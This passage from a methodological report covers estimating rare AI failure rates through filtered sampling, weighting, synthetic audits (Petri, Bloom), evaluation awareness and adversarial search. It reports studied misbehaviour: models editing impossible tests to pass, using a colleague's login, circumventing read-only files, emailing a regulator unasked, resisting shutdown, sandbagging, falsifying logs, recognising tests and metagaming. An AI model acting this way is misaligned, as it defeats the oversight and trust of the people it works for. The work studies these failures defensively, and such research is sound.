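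Selecting training data by topic adds another source of error, because the classifier may learn the topic instead of the behavior. In *Detection of Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) examined a widely used dataset built by searching Twitter for terms likely to appear alongside abuse. Many of the resulting tweets were about women as football commentators. The researchers trained a classifier on this dataset and ran it on 500 random tweets containing the words "football" or "sport". It labeled 70% of them abusive, but at most 5% were. The dataset's thousands of sexist and racist tweets are also weak evidence of how people in general write such tweets, because two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist ones and a single account wrote 99% of the racist ones.

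Whether a filter favors blatant cases depends on how it selects posts. Wiegand and colleagues compared six datasets by the share of abusive posts that contained an openly abusive word. The share was 65% to 77% in the three datasets that began with a random sample and added likely cases, and 33% to 51% in the three that selected by topic. Searching by topic can therefore find abuse expressed through stereotypes or sarcasm, which a list of insults would miss. A list of insults also collects posts that are merely rude. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) reports that text search lowers the share of abusive posts among offensive ones.

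The six datasets came from different websites, which might explain some of the differences between them. *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Razo and Kübler, 2020) avoided this problem by applying both methods to the same collections. Topic words lowered the share of abusive posts from 9.5% to 6.2% in comments from Wikipedia, and raised it only from 8.1% to 9.3% in comments from another platform. Searching the second collection for the word "Trump" raised it to 13.6%. Razo and Kübler concluded that the source of the text can matter more than the sampling method. The Wikipedia collection already contained extra posts by users blocked for personal attacks, so this test may understate the effect of a topic search on ordinary traffic. Still, it shows that an evaluator can't assume plausible keywords will make the target behavior more common in the sample, or predict by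 how much.

### Conversations that people share, rate or report

Even a perfect filter can find only what is in the collection. An evaluator without access to private traffic may gather conversations that users have posted online, but people tend to post what they find funny, shocking or impressive. Sharma and colleagues cite a study that identified six classes of harmful behavior in conversations with the companion app Replika that users had shared on Reddit. Such a collection can show what kinds of failure exist but not how often they occur, because nobody knows how many conversations those users did not post.

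The total number of volunteered conversations is known, but the volunteers may differ from other users. Sheahan and Carroll thought that people who agreed to publish their chats in WildChat might avoid sensitive subjects, and saw little reason to expect the data to predict real failure rates. The forecasts for ordinary chat were fairly accurate, so the bias from volunteering was evidently too small to ruin them, though the study could not separate this bias from the effects of the data's age.

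Conversations that users have rated seem to be about three times as likely as random ones to contain something relevant to the study. Anthropic's small model passed the large one 21.6% of a sample of conversations rated thumbs up or thumbs down, compared with 7.35% of random conversations. But searching only the thumbs-down conversations would have been a poor way to find the target behavior, because users gave a thumbs up more often than usual to conversations in which Claude might be distorting their beliefs or taking over their judgments or decisions.

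The image-sharing platform Pinterest has a similar difficulty with user reports. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak correlation between confirmed reports and the measured share of views that went to content breaking the platform's rules. One reason it gives is that people do not report material they were looking for. Similarly, users who want dangerous instructions from a chatbot probably won't report it for providing them.

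Changes over time in such data are also hard to interpret. In a sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, Sharma and colleagues found that moderate and severe cases became more common. They could not tell whether Claude's behavior had changed, users had become more willing to discuss personal troubles, or different people had started rating conversations. For instance, as models improve, users may have fewer simple mistakes to report, which would raise the share of other problems among rated conversations.

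### The unflagged remainder

Suppose ten million conversations contain 100 true cases, a rate of 1 per 100,000. A filter flags 10,000 conversations and catches 80 of the cases, so its recall is 80%. The grader reads all 10,000 and, for the sake of the example, makes no mistakes. (With cases this rare, even a few false positives would distort the count.)

The rate among flagged conversations is 80 in 10,000, or 0.8%, which is 800 times the true rate. Dividing the 80 cases by all ten million conversations gives 0.8 per 100,000. This is close to the true rate of 1 per 100,000, but the evaluator can't know that without checking the 9,990,000 unflagged conversations for missed cases.

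The unflagged conversations contain 20 cases, or about one in 500,000. If the evaluator grades 10,000 of them at random, there is a 98% chance of finding none. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the rate in the remainder is then 3/10,000, so

missed cases ≤ (3 / 10,000) × 9,990,000 ≈ 3,000

Adding the 80 known cases gives an upper bound of about 3,080, or 31 per 100,000. The true rate is 1 per 100,000.

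The evaluator would have got a tighter upper bound without the filter. Grading 20,000 conversations drawn at random from the whole collection takes the same number of labels and has an 82% chance of finding no case, in which case the upper bound would be 15 per 100,000. The filter provides a lower bound of 0.8 per 100,000 and 80 real cases to study.

Bringing the bound on missed cases down to 20 takes far more work:

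(3 / n) × 9,990,000 = 20, so n ≈ 1.5 million labels

Even this assumes that the grader finds no missed cases. In the example, 1.5 million unflagged conversations would contain three of the 20 missed cases on average. If the grader found three, the best estimate would be 20 missed cases and the upper bound about 52, so the overall rate would be at most 1.3 per 100,000.

With that many labels, the filter does improve the estimate. A plain random sample of 1.5 million conversations would contain about 15 cases and give a relative standard error of about 25%. Grading everything the filter flags plus 1.5 million of the rest brings this down to about 11%. Chance now affects only the count of missed cases, so for a given share of the remainder graded, the standard error falls by a factor of

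√(1 − recall)

which is 0.45 at 80% recall and 0.1 at 99%. Raising recall is therefore worth a good deal of extra grading of flagged conversations. If the evaluator lowered the threshold until the filter flagged 100,000 conversations and caught 95 cases, the extra 90,000 labels would cut the standard error in half.

### Weighting each case by its chance of selection

Survey statisticians have a standard way to combine flagged and unflagged items into one estimate. *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing* (2026), which describes how Pinterest measures the effects of product changes, cites Hansen and Hurwitz (1943) and Horvitz and Thompson (1952) as the basis for its unbiased estimates. In the Horvitz–Thompson method, the evaluator gives each conversation i a known probability πᵢ of reaching the grader. Each true case that the grader finds then counts as 1/πᵢ cases:

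**estimated number of cases = sum of 1/πᵢ over all true cases found**

A true case is selected with probability πᵢ and adds 1/πᵢ to the total when selected, so on average it adds exactly one. The estimate is therefore unbiased no matter how bad the filter is, as long as every conversation has some chance of selection. If the evaluator grades no conversations below the threshold, πᵢ is zero for them, and no weighting can recover the missed cases.

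In the example, each flagged conversation has a probability of 1 of being graded and counts once. Each unflagged conversation has a probability of 10,000 in 9,990,000, so any true case found there counts as 999. The grader finds none of the missed cases about 98% of the time, giving an estimate of 80, and finds one about 2% of the time, giving an estimate of 1,079. The average over many repetitions is the correct 100, but a single estimate will usually be somewhat too low and occasionally more than ten times too high.

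Large platforms reduce these jumps by making the chance of selection rise gradually with the filter's score. Every day, Pinterest gives each item the weight

w = Cᵛ (sᵞ + ε)

where C is the number of times users saw the item, s is the filter's risk score, and ε is a small constant that keeps even the lowest-scoring items in the draw. An item's chance on each draw, p, is its weight divided by the total weight of all items. In normal operation, Pinterest sets both exponents, ν and γ, to 1. If ε were 0.01, an item with a score of 0.99 would be 50 times as likely to enter the sample as an equally popular item with a score of 0.01. Pinterest then estimates the share of views that went to violating content as

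θ = Σ (C × Y / p) / Σ (C / p)

where both sums run over the sampled items and Y is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Dividing by p removes the filter's preference for risky items. Items too new to have a score get a typical one (the day's median, for instance), so that they stay in the draw.

A larger γ sends the grader more violations but makes the estimate depend on a few heavily weighted items. In simulations by Dobi and colleagues, values from 0.5 to 2 worked well and higher values did much worse. They also note that a drop in the accuracy of the filter's scores tends to widen the confidence interval but doesn't bias the estimate. Pinterest has run the system daily for more than a year, which shows that the method is practical at scale. The company keeps the absolute rates for sensitive policies confidential, so outsiders can't compare them with an independent measurement.

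YouTube used a similar method to estimate how many of its videos broke its rules, because uniform samples usually contained no violations of the rarer policies. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) describes several ways the method can go wrong. For example, if past samples contain no violations in a low-scoring group, a naive procedure will set the group's rate to zero and never sample from it again. People who upload forbidden videos can exploit this by making videos that the filter scores low. One remedy is to draw a fixed share λ of the sample from ordinary traffic, regardless of score. No weight can then exceed 1/λ, and Liu suggests a λ between 0.1 and 0.5.

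Confidence intervals can also be misleadingly narrow. When the sample happens to contain few low-scoring violations, both the estimate and its calculated standard error are too low. In one of Liu's simulations, a sample of 10,000 should have contained 6.7 low-scoring violations on average. About a third of the time it contained five or fewer, and the calculated standard error was then at least 9% too small. In the extreme case, as with the ten million conversations, the grader finds no missed case and the usual formula gives a standard error of zero for the remainder. An upper bound based on the rule of three is safer, although it is loose.

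Delays in grading can also bias the result. A platform that wants to remove bad videos quickly will review the highest-scoring ones first, so most of the unreviewed videos have low scores. Leaving them out makes violations look more common than they are. The platform can correct this by calculating a violation rate for each score group and weighting it by the group's real share of the traffic. This works if violating and harmless videos with the same score are equally likely to be waiting for review.

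The same weighting works for a model that nobody has used yet. The evaluator scores prefixes of old conversations, samples the risky ones more often, has the new model answer them, and divides each result by its prefix's selection probability. However, the filter has to score the prefixes before the new answers exist, and it may have learned mainly from the old model's mistakes. Failures on prefixes that look harmless are then rarely sampled and get large weights when they are, so the method measures the new model's most novel failures least precisely.

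### Rates published by chat services

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published estimates of how often sensitive conversations occur. They count different things in different units.

| Source | What it counts | Unit | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | Weekly users | 0.07% |
| | | Messages | 0.01% |
| OpenAI | Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | Weekly users | 0.15% |
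| | | Messages | 0.03% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | Conversations | 0.076% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Severe user vulnerability | Conversations | about 0.3% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Signs that the user adopted a distorted belief | Conversations | 0.048% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Signs that the user took an action against their own values | Conversations | 0.018% |

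*Estimates for ChatGPT from October 2025 and for Claude from December 2025.*

OpenAI's figures are base rates for the kinds of user input that might trigger a failure, not rates of failure by ChatGPT. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in 2025, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people a week. The two rates for psychosis and mania appear to use the same definition, so they can be combined. At about 25 messages per user per week, they imply that an affected user sends three or four messages related to psychosis or mania in a week.

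OpenAI warns that these are initial estimates that may change substantially as its definitions, methods and users change. With behaviors this rare, small differences in measurement can have a large effect on the estimates. The announcement gives no sample size, margin of error or recall, so readers can't tell how many relevant messages the detection system missed. If it missed half of them, the true rate per message would be twice the reported rate.

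The announcement also reports that an update to GPT-5 reduced undesirable responses in real traffic by 65% for mental health conversations and by about 80% for emotional reliance. A relative change is more robust than an absolute rate because the filter's recall cancels out if it misses the same share of failures before and after the update. Recall might not cancel here if the filter uses the model's answers, since an update that changes how the model writes can also change what the filter detects.

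OpenAI's tests on hard conversations gave larger improvements. Undesirable responses fell from 73% to 8% in the mental health test and from 50% to 3% in the emotional reliance test, reductions of 89% and 94%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built its new tests for these two areas around cases that its existing models handled badly. Such a test includes the old model's known failures but not those that only the new model makes, so it favors the new model. That probably accounts for part of the gap, and it may also help explain why hard prompts were less accurate than random sampling for forecasting real rates in most of the categories that Williams and colleagues compared. For suicide and self-harm, which OpenAI had been testing for longer, the reductions were similar, at 61% on the test and 65% in real traffic.

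In Anthropic's study, Sharma and colleagues tested the filter by running both the small model and the full grading on 5,000 rated conversations. The small model rejected 78.4% of them, including 11.7% of those that the large model graded as having moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, judgments or actions. If the filter missed the same share of severe cases in the main study, the rate of severe belief distortion would rise from 0.076% to about 0.086%. This correction is small, but it is larger than some of the published margins of error. The 95% interval for adopted beliefs, for example, runs from 0.045% to 0.052%, and it accounts for sampling error but not for missed cases.

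The recall may not carry over exactly, because the check used rated conversations, which differ from ordinary ones, and combined moderate cases with severe ones. The small model also rejected conversations in which the user had malicious intent, because the researchers did not think Claude should empower such users, so the rates exclude those conversations. The rates in the two rows about users' beliefs and actions are probably also underestimates, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to the conversation to mention it.

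Directly checking a sample of the 1,389,164 conversations that the small model rejected would be practical here, because severe belief distortion is 76 times as common as the behavior in the worked example. The main study found about 1,140 severe cases. If the large model graded 10,000 of the rejected conversations at random and found no severe cases, the small model could have missed at most about 420, and the overall rate could be no higher than about 0.10%.

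## Generating synthetic test inputs

When a developer first lets a model manage a company's servers, evaluators have no logs to search for situations in which the model might misuse that access. They can have a language model invent such situations, but they can't use the invented conversations to estimate how often the situations arise in real use.

### From a paragraph of instructions to a score

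Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses three models. An auditor plays the user and simulates the target's environment, the target model responds, and a grader scores the transcript. The evaluator supplies a seed, usually a paragraph describing the situation to test. Anthropic has since handed development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs, whose *Inspect Petri* comes with more than 170 ready-made seeds.

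In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) test for reward hacking, which here means making a program pass its tests without fixing it. In one seed, the auditor sets up a coding assistant and a program that has a real bug and a test no correct code could pass. The auditor, as the user, asks the target model to fix the code without touching the tests, and checks whether it changes the impossible test anyway. The auditor writes the system prompt, the files and the user's messages, and makes up the output of any command the target model runs. If the target model behaves well, the auditor tries other wordings, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation and continue differently.

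Bloom, a companion tool, starts from a behavior instead of a situation and works in four stages (Gupta, Fronsdal et al., 2025). First, a model reads a description of the target behavior and any example transcripts, and explains how the behavior comes about. It then drafts scenarios, each with a simulated user, a system prompt and a setting. Next, a model acts out each scenario with the target model over one or more turns. Finally, a grader scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for the presence of the behavior. Gupta and colleagues recommend Petri for discovering behaviors and Bloom for measuring how common they are.

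### What the percentages count

Bloom's main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7. This rate is an average over scenarios that a model invented to elicit the behavior, whereas the similarly named elicitation probability is defined for one fixed input. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they have no true rate to compare the elicitation rate with, because nobody knows how common most of these behaviors are.

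Bloom was tested on deliberately altered models. Each was a Claude model with a system prompt that gave it one of ten quirks, such as flattering users, and the grader could not see that prompt. Bloom clearly distinguished the altered model from the ordinary one for nine quirks. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often. Bloom can therefore detect a strong trait, but this kind of test can't show whether a reported rate of 20% should have been 2%.

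A Bloom conversation ends when the simulated user has brought about the behavior or has run out of turns, so the rate is the share of conversations in which the user succeeds. If a target model had an independent 5% chance of failing on each turn, it would fail in about 40% of ten-turn conversations. Real conversations are less regular. When Gupta and colleagues tested whether models acting as judges favor their own work, longer conversations tended to lower the rate because the model could take back a biased first answer.

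The name of a behavior can also mislead readers about what an evaluation measures. In Bloom's sabotage benchmark, the system prompt orders the target model to carry out a hidden harmful task. The benchmark therefore measures how often the model can and will follow such an order, which is very different from how often it would sabotage someone's work unprompted.

Petri gives each model an average score between 0 and 1 for each kind of behavior. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditors ran 181 seeds on every target model, and three graders scored the transcripts. The average depends on how many of the seeds could plausibly trigger the behavior, which Anthropic calls "largely arbitrary". Version 2.0 added 70 seeds to the original 111. If none of the new seeds can trigger a behavior, its average score falls by almost 40% even though the model hasn't changed. Anthropic therefore treats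 the scores mainly as comparisons between models.

### How the choice of scenarios moves the rate

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tested how often three coding models go beyond what the user asked for. They ran each model 100 times in each of three situations.

| Situation | What counts as overstepping | Cases per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
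| The model's own login fails, and a colleague's is in a nearby file | Using the colleague's login | 1 to 6 |
| The user only asks questions about the code | Changing files | 6 to 31 |
| The task requires editing a file that is read-only | Getting around the protection | 87 to 94 |

*Range across the three models that Lim and Neo tested.*

A test set with equal numbers of all three situations would give every model a rate between 31% and 44%. Without the read-only files, the rates would be between 3.5% and 18.5%. Neither range describes ordinary use, because the evaluators chose how often each situation occurs.

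The mix of scenarios can also change which model looks worst. GPT-5.6 Terra got around the file protection most often but was the least likely to change files when the user only asked questions (6 runs, compared with 31 for Kimi K3). Details within a scenario also affect the results. When Lim and Neo added a project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions, Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing so entirely, and Kimi K3 did so in only 13 runs. An evaluator would need to know how many real projects have such a rule to turn any of these figures into a rate for real use.

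Generators also tend to produce repetitive inputs. With Bloom's diversity setting at 0.2, a set of 50 conversations consists of ten scenarios plus four variations on each. Gupta and colleagues found that some scenarios bring out the behavior almost every time and others almost never, so variations on a scenario may add little information. If results within a scenario had a correlation of 0.5, the design effect would be 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, and the 50 conversations would provide about as much information as 17 independent ones.

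Even more varied test inputs still reflect the generator's tendencies. Gupta and colleagues had several models write questions for a test of political bias. GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral questions, while Grok 4 wrote more Democratic-leaning questions than any other model. Results also depend on which model plays the user. One of the ten quirks made the target model increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. With GPT-5 as the user, the altered and ordinary models differed by about one point on the ten-point scale, compared with about six points for other simulated users.

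Invented requests are often blunter than real ones, which can bias the measured rate of a behavior in either direction. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary Petri scenarios with more realistic versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to refuse when the harm was explicit but complied when the same harm was part of routine work. GPT-5.5 complied with blunt harmful requests more often than the other models, and the subtler requests that replaced them did not produce the same compliance.

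The target model may also never encounter the temptation in a scenario. In some of Lim and Neo's runs, it never ran a command that would have revealed the colleague's login. The rate of 1% to 6% is therefore the chance of finding the login multiplied by the chance of using it once found. Unless the evaluator reports these chances separately, a model that searches less thoroughly will look more trustworthy. Anthropic had the same problem with Petri 2.0 when it made opportunities for misconduct less obvious and some models overlooked them.

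### Models that recognize tests

Williams and colleagues measured how easily GPT-5.2 can tell a test from real use. They gave separate copies of GPT-5.2 the full transcripts of its runs and had them label each transcript as real traffic or an evaluation. Two monitors also checked the model's reasoning, one for statements that it was in an alignment test and the other for metagaming, OpenAI's term for reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee the model.

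| Conversations | Labeled as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (question answering) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
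| MonorepoBench (coding) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

*Evaluation awareness of GPT-5.2, as measured by Williams and colleagues.*

The detector labeled 98.9% to 100% of runs in each group of traditional evaluations as tests, mostly because of format cues such as exam-style questions and requests to produce a file called solution.py. Deployment simulation avoids these cues because its user messages are real. The detector also mistook some real conversations for tests, and these seem to have come mostly from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

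A model that recognizes a test when asked may not have noticed it unprompted. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore treat what a model mentions in its reasoning as a lower bound on its awareness, and its ability to tell tests from real use when asked as closer to an upper bound. For the scheming tests, these bounds are 27% and almost 100%, so how often GPT-5.2 had noticed it was being tested is very uncertain.

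### Why awareness can raise or lower a rate

A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will have a lower failure rate in the test than in use. The evidence for this is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Aranguri and Bloom, who found that awareness made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on a safety benchmark. It also cites Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who found little effect in open-weight reasoning models. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%. (The compliance gap is the difference in how often a model complies when it believes it is observed and when it doesn't.)

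Awareness that a scenario is artificial can also raise the failure rate. A model may decide that the scenario is fictional and nobody can get hurt, or it may recognize the test but misjudge what counts as passing. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly identifies an alignment test but concludes that the right answer is always to follow instructions.

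OpenAI compared a late stage of o3's capabilities training with the released version. In a test that gave the model a reason to underperform on purpose, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of runs and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In a test about falsifying logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The two rates moved in the same direction in both tests, whereas they should have moved in opposite directions if metagaming simply made o3 behave better. Alignment training took place between the two versions and may have changed both rates, so the comparison is not clean evidence of cause and effect. The model may also have stopped writing down its metagaming reasoning.

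A synthetic test input should make the model about as suspicious that it is being tested as the same request would in real use. Some suspicion may be realistic, because some real requests look like tests. When Kissane and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare pairs of real conversations, it tended to pick the harmful ones as the tests. If users' harmful requests make a model suspicious and therefore careful, a test that arouses no suspicion will overstate how often the model fails in real use.

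### Why Petri and WildChat rank models alike

Despite these biases, Petri and real conversations produce almost the same ranking of models. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts. GPT-5.4 Thinking flagged any answer it considered misaligned, without a fixed list of categories. Eleven of the models also appeared in a published chart of Petri scores. The two rankings of these eleven had a Spearman correlation of 0.973 and put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Moving one model two places would make the rankings identical.

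This agreement is surprising because Petri tests for things like deception and resistance to oversight, while most WildChat conversations are short and ordinary. Sheahan and Carroll suggest two explanations. Models may differ in some general safety factor that affects both everyday and high-stakes behavior. If so, tests on ordinary chats would provide evidence about rare, serious failures. Or Petri's overall score may depend mostly on common failures, such as complying too readily or making things up, which also appear in tests on WildChat. In that case, the agreement would be little evidence about the rare failures Petri is meant to find. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure which explanation is right.

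The models' ages could also account for some of the agreement. Newer models tend to do better on both measures, and any two measures on which models improve over time will rank old and new models similarly. Sheahan and Carroll had to infer the names of some models in the Petri chart from their release dates. A better test would compare models of about the same age on one behavior at a time. Lim and Neo's results suggest that the rankings would then agree less, since each of their three recent models was the worst in a different situation.

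Agreement about the ranking doesn't show that the rates are accurate, because the order would be the same if every Petri score were ten times too high.

### Making invented scenarios harder to recognize

Evaluators can check realism with the side-by-side comparison that Williams and colleagues used on simulated coding sessions. A judging model (the discriminator) sees a real transcript and an invented one and tries to pick the real one. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which it picks the invented transcript, so guessing would give 50%. Kissane and colleagues prefer this comparison to having a model rate single transcripts, because Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently labeled real coding sessions as tests.

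On the reward-hacking seeds, Petri's win rate was 4.6%, meaning the discriminator rarely mistook its conversations for real ones. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and program files to copy from raised the win rate to 32.8%, but Sonnet 4.5's rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. This is mildly reassuring about the earlier results. However, the discriminator was still right about two-thirds of the time, and a model might change its behavior only when it is nearly certain that a conversation is real.

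The same material helped much less in a scenario where the target model could prevent its own shutdown. With the real material alone, the win rate was close to zero. Rewriting the seed to be more plausible raised it to 15.0%, and adding the real material raised it only to 19.3%. Real material evidently helps little when the scenario itself is suspicious. Kissane and colleagues also gave the auditor real messages from vulnerable users as examples to imitate, but this did not make its chat prompts much more realistic.

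Ahlqvist and colleagues used more computing power to write each of the auditor's messages. The auditor drafts four versions, a copy of the target model criticizes each one, and the auditor revises them. After two rounds, another copy of the target model picks the version that looks most like real use.

| Target model | Win rate, ordinary Petri | Win rate, with revision | Score for concerning behavior |
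|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | rose |

*Effect of revising the auditor's messages, from Ahlqvist and colleagues.*

The opposite result for GPT-5.5 may not mean that awareness affects models differently, because the revision also changed what the scenarios contained. In the original scenarios, GPT-5.5 scored badly largely because it took drastic steps nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. It did so when it had proof of wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and nobody else to turn to. The realistic versions rarely combined all three. Some revised audits also drifted from the behavior they were supposed to test. For GPT-5.5, adherence to the seed fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1.

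For coding tests, Meridian Labs' *Dish* runs the target model inside real products such as Claude Code, with their own system prompts and tools, while the auditor simulates only the user and the tools' results. In tests by Ahlqvist and colleagues, *Dish* raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 3% for Opus 4.8.

Starting from a real case seems to work better. Lim and Neo took 100 coding sessions from a public collection, cut each one partway through, and had the auditor continue it toward one of their three situations. The graders scored only what happened after the cut. These continuations had a realism win rate of 42%, close to the 43% for the original sessions, while Petri scenarios written from scratch scored 29%. The comparison somewhat favors the continuations because the discriminator also saw the real first part of each session. The test also used only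 ten of the 100 sessions, and the discriminator, DeepSeek V4 Flash, may be easier to fool than the models in the other two studies.

Even a win rate of 50% would not make the measured rate correct. A hundred near-copies of one real conversation would all look genuine but represent only that conversation. Lim and Neo's study used real sessions, but it added an invented failed login and read-only file, and nobody knows how often these occur.

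### Taking the traffic share from real data

An evaluator can estimate the overall rate of a behavior by multiplying its elicitation probability, measured on synthetic inputs, by the traffic share of that type of input, taken from weighted samples of real conversations. For example, OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a target model gave bad answers to 5% of synthetic messages of this type, the estimated overall rate would be 0.0001 × 0.05, or five bad answers per million messages.

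This works only if the synthetic messages resemble the real ones in severity. Suppose that 90% of the real messages are mild and 10% acute, and that the model fails on 1% of the mild ones and 20% of the acute ones. Its true failure rate for the whole type is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%

A generator that writes equal numbers of inputs for the two groups would produce a rate of 10.5%, which is 3.6 times the real rate. The evaluator can correct this by measuring the rate in each group separately and weighting each rate by the group's real share of inputs.

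The correction fails if synthetic and real inputs differ within a group, and wording alone can change the elicitation probability considerably. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) compares synthetic and real prompts for package hallucination, in which a model recommends software packages that don't exist. An attacker can publish malicious code under the invented name. All five models tested hallucinated packages more often on prompts written by a language model than on real questions from the programming site Stack Overflow. The study treats the rates on real questions as lower bounds for actual use. That follows only if users send prompts like the synthetic ones, and Stack Overflow questions aren't a random sample of what people ask a chatbot either.

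A few real inputs can reveal a large mismatch in difficulty between synthetic and real inputs. Suppose the target model fails on 10% of one group of synthetic inputs, and a filter has found 40 real inputs of the same kind. If the two sets are equally hard, the model should fail on about four of the real inputs, and the chance of no failures is only 1.5%. If it fails on none, the synthetic inputs are probably too hard, unless the filter favored easy cases.

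Evaluators can't run this check for a model that is about to manage servers for the first time. They can still report a conditional rate, such as the share of runs in which the model uses a colleague's login after finding it. To report an overall rate, they would also have to assume how often models will find a login, and they should state that assumption alongside the result.

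## Searching for inputs that cause failures

Adversarial search uses the tested model's answers to help choose the next inputs, unlike an evaluation in which a model writes 200 scenarios and each is run once. The search is therefore an optimization problem, where the goal is to find the input x with the highest elicitation probability, e(x). The rate in real use is instead the average of e(x) over the reference distribution.

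### People, rewriting models and trained investigators

Human red teams try things and follow up on whatever looks promising. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues describe a two-week test in which twenty AI researchers interacted, as ordinary users and as attackers, with AI agents in a live laboratory. The agents had their own email accounts and file systems and could run commands. The paper presents eleven cases, including agents that obeyed people other than their owners. Human testers can recognize a failure that nobody defined in advance, but they search slowly.

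A language model can do the same work faster. This attacking model proposes an input, the target model answers, a grader scores the answer, and the attacking model uses the score to revise the input. *BLOOM-WILT* adds this loop to Bloom and also skews the target model's choice of words toward the behavior. One test measured how strongly a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, encouraged self-harm on a scale from 0 to 100%, using the same 100 scenarios for each method. The average was 23.5% with one try per scenario and 51% when the evaluator kept the highest-scoring of several tries. Revising the inputs raised it to 66%, and skewing the word choices as well raised it to 100%.

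Both kinds of search start over with each new goal. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) instead train a model, called an investigator, to write prompts that elicit any behavior it is given. They first train it to guess the prompt from a response, then use reinforcement learning to reward prompts that make the target behavior likely. The training objective also rewards fluency and diversity, because an investigator rewarded only for success could write gibberish or repeat one working prompt. The investigators succeeded on 100% of the AdvBench requests they attacked.

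The ideal investigator would draw prompts from the posterior distribution, meaning the distribution of inputs given that a failure has occurred. By Bayes' rule,

p(x | failure) = p(x) × e(x) / Σ p(x′) e(x′)

where p(x) is the probability of the input before anything is known about the answer. If p(x) were the reference distribution, these prompts would be a fair sample of the natural inputs that lead to failures. A fluency term only approximates this, since plausible text is not necessarily text that users often send. Even a perfect sample of failures would leave the overall rate unknown, because that rate is the denominator, and drawing from the posterior doesn't reveal it.

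### Existence and frequency

Finding one input that causes a failure proves that the failure exists, but it doesn't show how often that input occurs in traffic. The eleven cases in *Agents of Chaos* are good evidence that such agents can go wrong in these ways, but they don't show how often an office that used the agents would have trouble.

A search that finds nothing proves much less. The rule of three doesn't apply, because the attempts are not independent draws from any traffic. The search may have stopped too soon. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* gives the example of a technique that looks entirely ineffective after thousands of attempts but works after a million. The search may also have covered the wrong kind of input. If a failure occurs only when the user uploads a long spreadsheet, rewording short questions won't reveal it.

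Evaluators can measure how much a search misses by planting failures in a model and checking whether the search finds them. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes such a test, in which an investigator agent had to uncover a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model. A single run succeeded 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many runs raised this to 42%. The agent tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, which presumably makes repeated runs less useful than their number suggests.

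Suppose an evaluator thinks there is an even chance that a new model has a flaw of this kind, and that the pooled search would find it 42% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the probability of a flaw falls only from 50% to

0.58 / (0.58 + 1) ≈ 37%

This assumes that the search never reports a flaw in a sound model. It also assumes that real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, which is hard to check.

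### What moves an attack success rate

The usual result of adversarial testing is an attack success rate. Some studies calculate it as the share of attempts that succeed, but most count goals, such as getting the model to explain how to build a phishing site. A goal typically counts as achieved if any attempt at it works. With k independent attempts at an elicitation probability of e, the chance of at least one success is

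1 − (1 − e)ᵏ

An input with a 5% elicitation probability therefore succeeds at least once in 100 tries with 99.4% probability.

| Elicitation probability | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 32% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 98% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

*Chance of at least one success on a goal, by number of independent attempts.*

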